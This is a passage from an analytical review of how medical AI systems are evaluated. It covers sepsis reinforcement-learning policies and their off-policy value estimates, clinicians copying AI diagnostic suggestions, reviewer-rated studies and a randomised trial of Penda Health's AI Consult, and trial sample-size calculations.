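*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that, in the original paper's own figures, giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 versions of the model that its developers built. Jeter and colleagues argued that a method with this result could not be trusted to show that the AI was better. When a patient died despite good care, the death counted against the clinicians, but it hardly affected the AI's score if the AI would have acted differently.

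In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug estimate was not comparable because it used only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI could not have benefited from the same bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They also rejected the claim that the method favoured the AI. When two rules differ, little can be inferred about either, regardless of which was right.

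The reply explains the no-drug result convincingly, but it also confirms that the method can give a high score to a bad rule by selecting healthier patients. The AI's higher average dose doesn't rule out a subtler form of this bias, because a rule can recommend plenty of vasopressor overall while the stays that match it, and so carry most of the weight in its estimate, are mostly short and uncomplicated. Reporting the effective sample size and how ill the patients were in the most heavily weighted stays would help show whether this happened.

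Jeter and colleagues also built a version of the system, and it recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours. This is weaker evidence. Komorowski and colleagues objected that it was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves little. The critics' complaint about four-hour steps is stronger. A patient's pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within four hours, so the average for that step may look normal. The software could then learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the steps were coarse and called them a first compromise.

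The two sides also disagreed about which outcome to reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the software to learn from short-term results, such as restored blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues kept survival as the only goal because trials have shown that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen survival.

The system's developers defended its safety by noting that it chose only among actions clinicians took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken its recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had done so 5% of the time or less, so there is little evidence about that action's effects. The developers described their work as a proof of concept, far from ready for patients, and called for prospective tests.

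A learned policy can also change for reasons unrelated to medicine. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, varying only the random starting point, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that sepsis policies also changed with the input measurements, the length of the time step, the reward and the random seed.

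### When to start vasopressin

OVISS, a reinforcement learning study published in *JAMA* in 2025, examined the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. This is easier to study because a single yes-or-no choice should leave many more patients whose treatment matches the policy than 25 combinations of doses would.

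According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned rule recommended starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while clinicians started it at about 0.37. Guidelines suggest 0.25 to 0.50. Doctors can understand a recommendation to start earlier, and researchers can test it.

Vasopressin also has randomised trials for comparison. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that the two large ones, VASST and VANISH, did not show lower mortality overall. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution because OVISS found a larger benefit than that estimate would suggest. But it adds that patient selection and timing may matter.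 In VASST, for example, patients on lower doses of norepinephrine had a 90-day mortality of 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without. The hypothesis behind OVISS is therefore plausible, although later trials often fail to confirm subgroup results.

A randomised trial can test part of a sepsis treatment policy, such as when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between recommending that doctors start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms and recommending that they wait until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the hospital's schedule sets the recommended threshold, a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient can't determine the patient's group. Doctors may still depart from the recommendation,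 which would make any real difference look smaller.

VASSPR compares starting treatment early with starting it late, and does not test an AI system. If starting early proves better, the result will support the general direction of the OVISS rule but not its choices for individual patients. Zhao (2026) finds in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that prospective evaluations of learned policies are scarce throughout medicine. Zhao recommends moving in stages from old records to silent trials, in which nobody acts on the system's recommendations, and then to controlled use.

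### SepsisAgent and its three kinds of score

SepsisAgent combines this line of research with a language model. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained it on sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, using the same four-hour steps and grid of 25 actions as the AI Clinician. The agent proposes a few doses, uses a simulator to predict how the patient would respond to each, and then chooses a dose. It first learned from examples that ended in the doctors' recorded action, and then by trial and error on simulated patients.

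Wu and colleagues report three kinds of score on 725 test stays. The first is estimated value, calculated in three ways: a doubly robust estimate (DR), weighted importance sampling (WIS) and a version of WIS that applies the weights at each step (WPDIS). The second is the share of actions that follow a short list of sepsis guideline rules. The third is the share of extreme errors, which are either overdosing (a high dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high) or underdosing (no vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low).

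| | Clinicians | AI Clinician | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-4B, before training | SepsisAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 5.06 | 5.98 | 8.17 | 7.79 | 10.01 |
| WIS | 5.27 | 9.94 | 9.09 | 7.34 | 11.14 |
| WPDIS | 10.82 | 9.88 | 13.98 | 18.76 | 23.40 |
| Follows guidelines | 94.76% | 87.24% | 96.43% | 78.00% | 97.95% |
| Underdosing | 0.35% | 0.53% | 1.19% | 0.62% | 0.08% |
| Overdosing | 0.19% | 2.34% | 2.58% | 2.13% | 0.14% |

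Showing the scores together is useful because they disagree. Gemini 3 Flash followed the guideline rules more often than the clinicians did but overdosed patients more than 13 times as often, which guideline adherence alone would not have shown. The rules for extreme errors depend on the patient's condition and not on what the clinicians did, so an agent gets no automatic credit for copying the clinicians.

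The estimated values are much harder to believe. Qwen3-4B, the small general-purpose model from which Wu and colleagues built SepsisAgent, outscored the clinicians on all three estimates before it had any sepsis training. It broke the guideline rules in 22% of its actions and overdosed patients about 11 times as often as the clinicians. Such a model is unlikely to save more lives than intensive care doctors. The estimates are probably too high for policies that differ from the clinicians', as they were for a policy of giving no drugs in the AI Clinician study.

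In training, the reward was 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with smaller amounts for changes in organ function and blood lactate. About 33% of the patients died within 90 days, which gives an average of 15 × 0.67 − 15 × 0.33 ≈ 5.1, almost exactly the clinicians' DR score. If the evaluation used the same scale, SepsisAgent's DR score of 10.01 would correspond to a mortality of about 17%, roughly half the actual rate. Its WPDIS score of 23.40 is well above the 15 points it would receive if every patient survived.

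The published formula for WPDIS can explain part of this. At each step, it averages the rewards over only the patients still in the data. If two patients each earn 15 for surviving, and one leaves the data after the first step and the other after the second, the formula gives 15 ÷ 2 for the first step plus 15 for the second. The total is 22.5, more than either patient earned. The same fault would explain why the clinicians' WPDIS score is twice their WIS score, when the two should be about equal because the clinicians' own decisions produced the data.

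Zhao recommends that studies report several estimates, the effective sample size and uncertainty intervals, and warns that agreement between estimates doesn't remove the assumptions they share. Wu and colleagues' results table has several estimates but no effective sample size or uncertainty intervals. The stays average about 12 steps, so a fixed rule with an 80% chance of agreeing with clinicians at each step would match every step in about 50 of the 725 stays. At 60% agreement, it would do so in one or two.

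SepsisAgent's guideline and safety scores are better evidence, with some limits. Its training penalised guideline violations, so its high adherence shows mainly that the training worked. Its training did not include the rules for extreme errors, so its low rates of these errors are more impressive, especially compared with other AI systems. But it overdosed only slightly less often than clinicians. If the rates cover all of the roughly 8,500 decisions, it made about 12 overdoses and clinicians made about 16.

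The simulator's predictions can also be wrong. In one published example, a 76-year-old man has a platelet count of 151. The simulator predicts that four hours later it will be 59 if he receives a little fluid and 220 if he receives a medium amount, a difference that the fluid could not plausibly cause. The agent chooses the highest dose of fluid, partly because the simulator predicts that this dose will lead to the best lactate level. The next update on the patient includes a negative level of a liver enzyme, which is impossible. Errors like these could make an agent that plans carefully choose worse treatment than one that ignores the simulator.

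### Training and testing on real outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid want many more evaluations to be based on what happened to patients. Of the 180 potentially reusable treatment benchmarks they found, only the 16 mentioned earlier used real outcomes. They also found that, among the recent general-purpose medical models they examined, only small models that process sequences of coded events had been trained on treatments together with their outcomes. The large language models had learned about treatment mostly from text, whereas doctors spend years of residency seeing what happens to the patients they treat.

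Kaul and Khurshid propose training models on long-term patient records and testing them largely on randomised experiments. A model would have to predict the result of a completed trial. Where no trial exists, researchers could emulate one by defining the trial they would have liked to run and selecting patients from the records who fit it.

Asking models to predict trial results avoids much of the trouble with importance sampling. Trials assign treatments at random, so models aren't rewarded for copying doctors' habits, and doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment don't bias the comparison. A model that confidently expected vasopressin to cut deaths sharply in all patients with septic shock would lose marks when its prediction was checked against the results of VASST and VANISH. But a language model may already have read the results of published trials, so the fairest questions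 would come from trials that report after the model's training ends, as VASSPR might.

Existing benchmarks built on trials don't work well for determining which treatment is better. Many measure whether a trial succeeded commercially, and one counts a trial as a failure if it recruited too few patients.

Kaul and Khurshid answer the objection about privacy by arguing that medical models already train on sensitive records, and that techniques exist for learning about groups without exposing individuals. They largely concede the objection that medical records are fragmented and much harder to use than text, and they expect the change to take years and require investment in data. They also deny that a focus on outcomes would devalue work on diagnosis and other intermediate tasks, since better treatment depends on those tasks.

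The most important objection for agents is that trials also have flaws. A trial may be too small, lose patients or exclude the kinds of patients hospitals usually treat. Kaul and Khurshid reply that a model can account for these features when it predicts a trial's result. Trials also report average effects. Data on individual participants can support conclusions about subgroups, but conclusions about a single person need stronger assumptions. An agent that predicts trial results accurately may therefore still choose the wrong dose for a particular patient at a particular hour. Most trials also compare only two or three strategies, far fewer than the courses of treatment an agent could choose over a three-day stay.

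Training on records also reintroduces the hidden confounders. A model trained on treated patients' outcomes will learn that those who received large doses of vasopressor often died. Unless the records or the study design show why doctors chose those doses, more outcome data will only strengthen the mistaken inference that the doses caused the deaths.

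## AI advice in working clinics: agreement, reviewed errors and patient outcomes

Past records can't show how patients would have fared on an AI system's advice, but in some clinics AI systems already advise clinicians during visits. Researchers there can compare the advice with the clinicians' decisions, ask other doctors to review both, and follow the patients. Agreement between the AI and the clinician is harder to interpret here than in a test on past records, because the clinician may have taken the answer from the AI.

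### When the clinician has seen the answer

Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, analysed 102,059 online visits to a practice affiliated with K Health, an American technology company. Before each visit, AI software asked the patient roughly 25 questions and listed up to five likely diagnoses. The clinician read the list and a summary of the answers, talked to the patient by text or video, and recorded a diagnosis. That diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and first on the list in 60.9%.

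The paper presents these figures as accuracy, but the clinicians whose diagnoses served as the reference could see the AI's list, whereas most tumour boards decided before anyone consulted the software. The reference diagnoses may therefore be partly copied from the AI. If the AI suggests a sinus infection for a patient with a cold and the clinician accepts it, the error counts as a correct answer. For this reason, the systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) classes the 84.2% as concordance.

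Even occasional copying by clinicians can noticeably raise their rate of agreement with the AI. Suppose a clinician working alone would choose the AI's top diagnosis in half of her visits. If she accepts the AI's suggestion without thought in one visit in five and decides independently in the rest, agreement rises from 50% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, with no improvement in the AI.

Retraining can add to the problem. During the study, K Health retrained its model for six conditions on diagnoses from the same practice, and agreement for those conditions rose from 96.6% to 98.0%. The model may have improved, but agreement could also have risen because the model learned from clinicians who had used its earlier suggestions and accepted some of its mistakes.

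The choice of visits also raised the agreement rate. The researchers left out 15,736 visits in which the clinician recorded a vague diagnosis or more than one. If the AI had missed all of these, agreement would have been 73%. Among the visits they kept, agreement was 98.9% for bladder infections, the most common diagnosis, but 32.9% for asthma. In an editorial on the study, *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, Kueper (2023) notes that 12 of 71 less common diagnoses never appeared on the AI's list.

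Zeltzer and colleagues checked for copying in 220 of the visits. Three clinicians read the AI's interview with each patient but not its list of diagnoses, the treating clinician's diagnosis or the conversation between clinician and patient. On average, the reviewers' diagnoses were on the AI's list 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the treating clinicians' diagnoses. Heavy copying should have made the treating clinicians' figure higher. But they also learned new facts by talking to the patient, which could have led them away from the list, and this may have offset the effect of copying. The reviewers also relied on the AI's choice of questions. All three gave the same diagnosis in only 128 cases. The AI's top suggestion matched theirs in 97 of these, and the treating clinician's diagnosis matched in 95.

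### Showing the advice to some doctors and hiding it from others

An experiment can help distinguish doctors who copy an AI's advice from those who reach the same conclusion independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in 140, chosen at random. Three other doctors, who didn't know in which consultations the suggestions had been shown, compared the diagnoses with the correct ones. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

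| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion was right | 89 of 140 (63.6%) | 73 of 120 (60.8%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI | 102 of 140 (72.9%) | 66 of 120 (55.0%) |
| Matched when the AI was right | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |
| Matched when the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |

The doctors' agreement with the AI was about 6 points below the AI's accuracy when they could not see its suggestions, and about 9 points above it when they could. A researcher who had only the agreement rates would think the AI was much better in the consultations where the doctors saw its suggestions.

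The results for wrong suggestions are less certain. After adjustment, doctors were 17 percentage points more likely to match a wrong suggestion if they had seen it, but the confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so chance could explain the difference. Doctors who had not seen the suggestion still made the same mistake in 40% of these cases, presumably because some cases mislead both doctors and the AI. Scoring the AI against answers from doctors who never saw its advice would therefore still have counted some of its errors as correct.

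An older experiment, reported in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, gives firmer evidence. When physicians saw the AI's list, 70.2% of their diagnoses matched it, compared with 55.1% when they did not, a statistically significant difference. The pattern was the same when the AI was wrong, and physicians who saw a wrong list took 56% of their diagnoses from it.

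Doctors who follow an AI's advice may be serving their patients well. In the Spanish study, doctors listed up to three diagnoses per consultation, and the share of lists that included the correct one rose from about 62% to 75% with the AI's help. Evaluators can keep that benefit and prevent the AI from influencing the answer key if clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

### Reviewing the disagreements

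Independent doctors can also review the cases where the AI and the clinician disagreed, as the Bangkok panel did for Watson's cancer treatments. Where the AI and the clinician propose the same plan, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases cancel out of the comparison:

P(AI right) − P(clinician right) = P(only AI right) − P(only clinician right).

Reviewing only the disagreements is therefore enough to show which side does better, and it saves a great deal of expert time. To find out how good either side is, reviewers must also check some of the agreements, which the Bangkok panel did not do.

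*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic that uses K Health's software. The AI and the physician counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the tests and any referral, which happened in 262 visits (56.8%). Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. Two or three of them scored the AI's plan and the treating physician's for each visit. Each sampled agreement counted about three times in the totals, so that the 85 represented all 262.

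| Reviewers' rating | AI | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Reviewers scored the AI's plan higher than the physician's in 20.8% of visits and lower in 11.3%. By their standard, the AI did better than a perfect copy of these physicians would have. In about 5% of visits, they rated both plans inadequate or potentially harmful.

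The reviewers' standard partly explains the AI's lead. They defined optimal care as an appropriate diagnosis with treatment that followed guidelines, allowing for the patient's circumstances. The AI also uses rules taken from guidelines, combined with models trained on medical records. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. The reviewers' examples of inadequate care include treating a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a urine test. The AI may well have been right about such patients, but the study did not follow them to see whether the tests helped.

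The reviewers were also not blinded. They could tell the AI's recommendations from the physicians' because only the AI's came in a fixed format. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped carry out the reviews. The Bangkok panel did not know the source of either treatment plan, which shows that blinding is possible if researchers put both plans into the same format.

Many of the disputed cases were also hard to judge. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two reviewers' scores for one of the plans differed by more than one level, and a third reviewer joined them to discuss the case. The published kappa of 0.756 measures agreement between the final scores, after these discussions, so it probably overstates how well the reviewers agreed independently.

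The AI and the physician also worked from different information. The AI made its recommendations before the video visit, using the patient's answers and medical record. The physician then saw and spoke to the patient. Some patients first mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection during the visit, or contradicted what they had told the AI about breathlessness. Others had a visible condition, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye, that the AI had misdiagnosed.

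Reviewers read the transcript of the visit, so they could mark the AI down for overlooking facts it never had, as in the tumour board studies. They did not watch the video, so they may have marked physicians down for sound decisions based on what the physicians saw. Physicians could scroll down to read the AI's recommendations, but nobody recorded whether they did.

The results apply only to cases that suited the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues chose symptoms the AI had handled well before and excluded 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, because its confidence was too low for it to give full advice.

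### Fewer errors on review at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one means optional advice. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but may reject it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

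Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda had randomly given half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

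Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Because the physicians were blinded, their disagreement should not have favoured either group. A more serious problem is that they saw only the written record, where an unrecorded step can look like an error, and the tool prompts officers to write more. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

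Penda also encouraged officers to act on the alerts by telling each of them how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group, but stayed at about 40% in the group where the tool ran without showing its advice.

This rise in agreement with the AI benefits patients only if the alerts are right, and the physicians' ratings suggest that many were. The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment check was red and 33.6% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was unrelated to the colour of the alert.

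OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. The physicians' ratings of the visits showed a 12.7% fall in treatment errors, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 21.5% fall. The physicians' figure is safer to rely on because GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model that gave the advice.

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians had found a treatment error in about half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients reached felt better. Most of these errors evidently made no difference that a patient could feel within eight days. Some may still have mattered, since a needless antibiotic can promote resistance without making the patient feel worse.

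### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. None of the patients, the staff who telephoned them or the physicians who decided which events counted as treatment failure knew which group a patient was in.

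Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At another, they saw 90 and 585. For example, a tool might cut failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at a second. If the AI group saw 70% of its patients at the first clinic and the control group saw 30% there, the overall failure rates would be about 2.3% with the tool and 1.9% without it, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

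In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts again rated care more highly with the tool. The odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Yet the trial found no clear improvement in specific areas of care, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, and care for high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Some of these patient groups were small, but the contrast again suggests that better notes may explain part of the higher ratings.

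Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering advice, which is what a clinic buying the tool needs to know, but it may underestimate the effect of following that advice. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from the tool during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began.

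### How many patients a trial needs

In both Penda studies the ratings improved, while the evidence on patients was too imprecise to show whether they benefited. When most patients recover anyway, a trial has to be very large to settle the question. For two equal groups in which a share *p*₁ and a share *p*₂ of patients do badly, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

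With these constants, a real difference of that size has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Agweyu and colleagues planned their study to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They multiplied the required sample size by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and allowed for losing 10% of patients. The table applies the same adjustments to smaller effects.

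| Share of patients who do badly | Total from the formula | Total with both allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Failure falls from 2% to 1% | 4,600 | 7,700 |
| Failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 21,600 | 36,000 |
| Failure falls from 2% to 1.74% | 85,000 | 142,000 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 109,000 | 182,000 |

The trial's target of 9,000 patients was enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, but an effect that large was optimistic. The earlier study had found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if every treatment failure came from such an error, and all errors were equally dangerous, failures would have fallen only from 2% to 1.74%. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the worst errors. The trial's own adjusted estimate corresponds to a fall from 2% to about 1.5%, which would take about 36,000 patients to detect reliably.

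Admissions and deaths are less open to interpretation than treatment failure, but only 14 occurred with the tool and 17 without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest change in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. An infant with an undetected heart defect might seem well for those two weeks and be counted as a success. Longer follow-up would catch more of these cases, but it would cost more, and researchers would lose contact with more patients.

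Researchers could also enrol patients who are more likely to do badly. If 20% of them would otherwise have a poor outcome, a trial with the same allowances needs only about 3,000 patients to detect a fall to 15%. But the result might not hold for lower-risk patients, such as the many who come to a clinic with a cough or a rash and soon recover.
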